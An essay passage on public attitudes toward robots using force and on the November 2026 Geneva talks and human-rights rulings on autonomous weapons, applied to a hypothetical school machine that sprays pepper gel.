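Surveys suggest that many people like the idea of a robot that defends someone. In *Robot Self-defense*, Duarte, Shiomi and colleagues (2022) showed eight animated videos of violent encounters between humans and robots to about 300 people online. Respondents largely accepted a robot using force to help a human. Cooney and colleagues then used eight videos to compare opinion in Japan and the United States. People in both countries generally accepted robot self-defence, with some cultural differences.

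Those differences of half a point may have little to do with views on robots, because people in different countries often use rating scales differently, and Japanese respondents tend to avoid the ends of the scale. People who volunteer for online surveys may also be more comfortable with technology than most parents. A more serious limitation is that respondents had nothing at stake when they watched a cartoon fight. The attacker in the video was also obvious, so their answers can't show what they would think after the robot had sprayed the wrong boy.

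People can also approve of a robot using force without approving of it acting independently. *Trust in Robot Self-Defense* (2023), a follow-up by the same group, reports that people would prefer a competent, tele-operated robot that tries to help. This fits the public reaction in San Francisco, where many residents objected even to remotely operated lethal robots.

In *Sacrifice one for the good of many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) report two online experiments with 316 people in total. Participants read about a runaway train in a mine that was about to kill several miners. Either a repairman or a repair robot could divert it, killing one person instead. Participants expected the robot, more than the man, to divert the train, and they blamed the robot more for doing nothing.

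A school might conclude, probably correctly, that parents would not forgive a machine that did not intervene in a stabbing. But the experiment is weak evidence for letting a machine use force, because it is a version of the trolley problem and differs from the corridor in the same ways. People may also blame a school whose machine uses force by mistake, and that blame may be worse than the blame for failing to act. Heyns cites psychological research indicating that people would react more angrily to an atrocity caused by an algorithm than to the same atrocity caused by humans.

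Public opinion is relevant to whether a school should install a machine without asking anyone, but it can't show that the machine would be right to spray a particular boy. A majority also has no authority to waive his rights.

### The treaty talks of November 2026

States have spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its parties held a review conference in Geneva from 16 November 2026 and finished early on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty.

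The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a detailed account of the drafting, though Løvold's employer, Lex International, favours a treaty. A clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Over the last night, its supporters gave up one phrase after another to win over Russia and the United States. By half past three in the morning, they had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and dropped a reference to prohibitions and restrictions.

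That left a two-year mandate for a group of government experts to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, pointing out that 163 states had supported a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, was among the countries that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

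The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots asks for much the same. Either proposal would prohibit an autonomous nozzle in a school, no matter how mild the gel is.

### Whether any of this covers policing

A treaty from these talks would probably not apply in a school. The convention concerns armed conflict, and a 2001 amendment excludes riots and isolated acts of violence. The Geneva drafts were mostly about clarifying the law of war. A rule for armies would not necessarily carry over to police, either. States have banned tear gas and pepper spray as methods of warfare but still allow them in law enforcement.

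Human Rights Watch therefore wants a treaty that covers peacetime policing as well as war. The UN human rights office has given another reason to look beyond armies. Before the conference, it warned that autonomous weapons that target people could become increasingly accessible to criminal organisations unless states prohibit them, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). If that happened, a school might need protection from such a weapon.

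Human rights bodies have gone further than the treaty talks, though without making binding law. The UN Human Rights Committee interprets the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most states have joined. In a comment published in 2019, the committee said that states should not develop or operate autonomous weapons lacking human compassion and judgement, in war or in peace, unless their use conforms with the right to life. It was more definite in a 2020 comment, saying that police must never use fully autonomous weapons capable of lethal force against people at an assembly without meaningful human intervention. That prohibition doesn't cover the school's machine, because a knife fight in a corridor isn't an assembly and pepper gel isn't normally lethal.

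In 2016, two UN experts, Maina Kiai and Heyns, had proposed a broader rule that officers at assemblies must personally control any release of force. That rule would cover gel, but it was a recommendation and concerned officers, while the drone pilots in Austin work for a private company. Heyns had anticipated this in 2014, when he asked the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights to convene experts on less-lethal weapons and unmanned systems in both law enforcement and private security.
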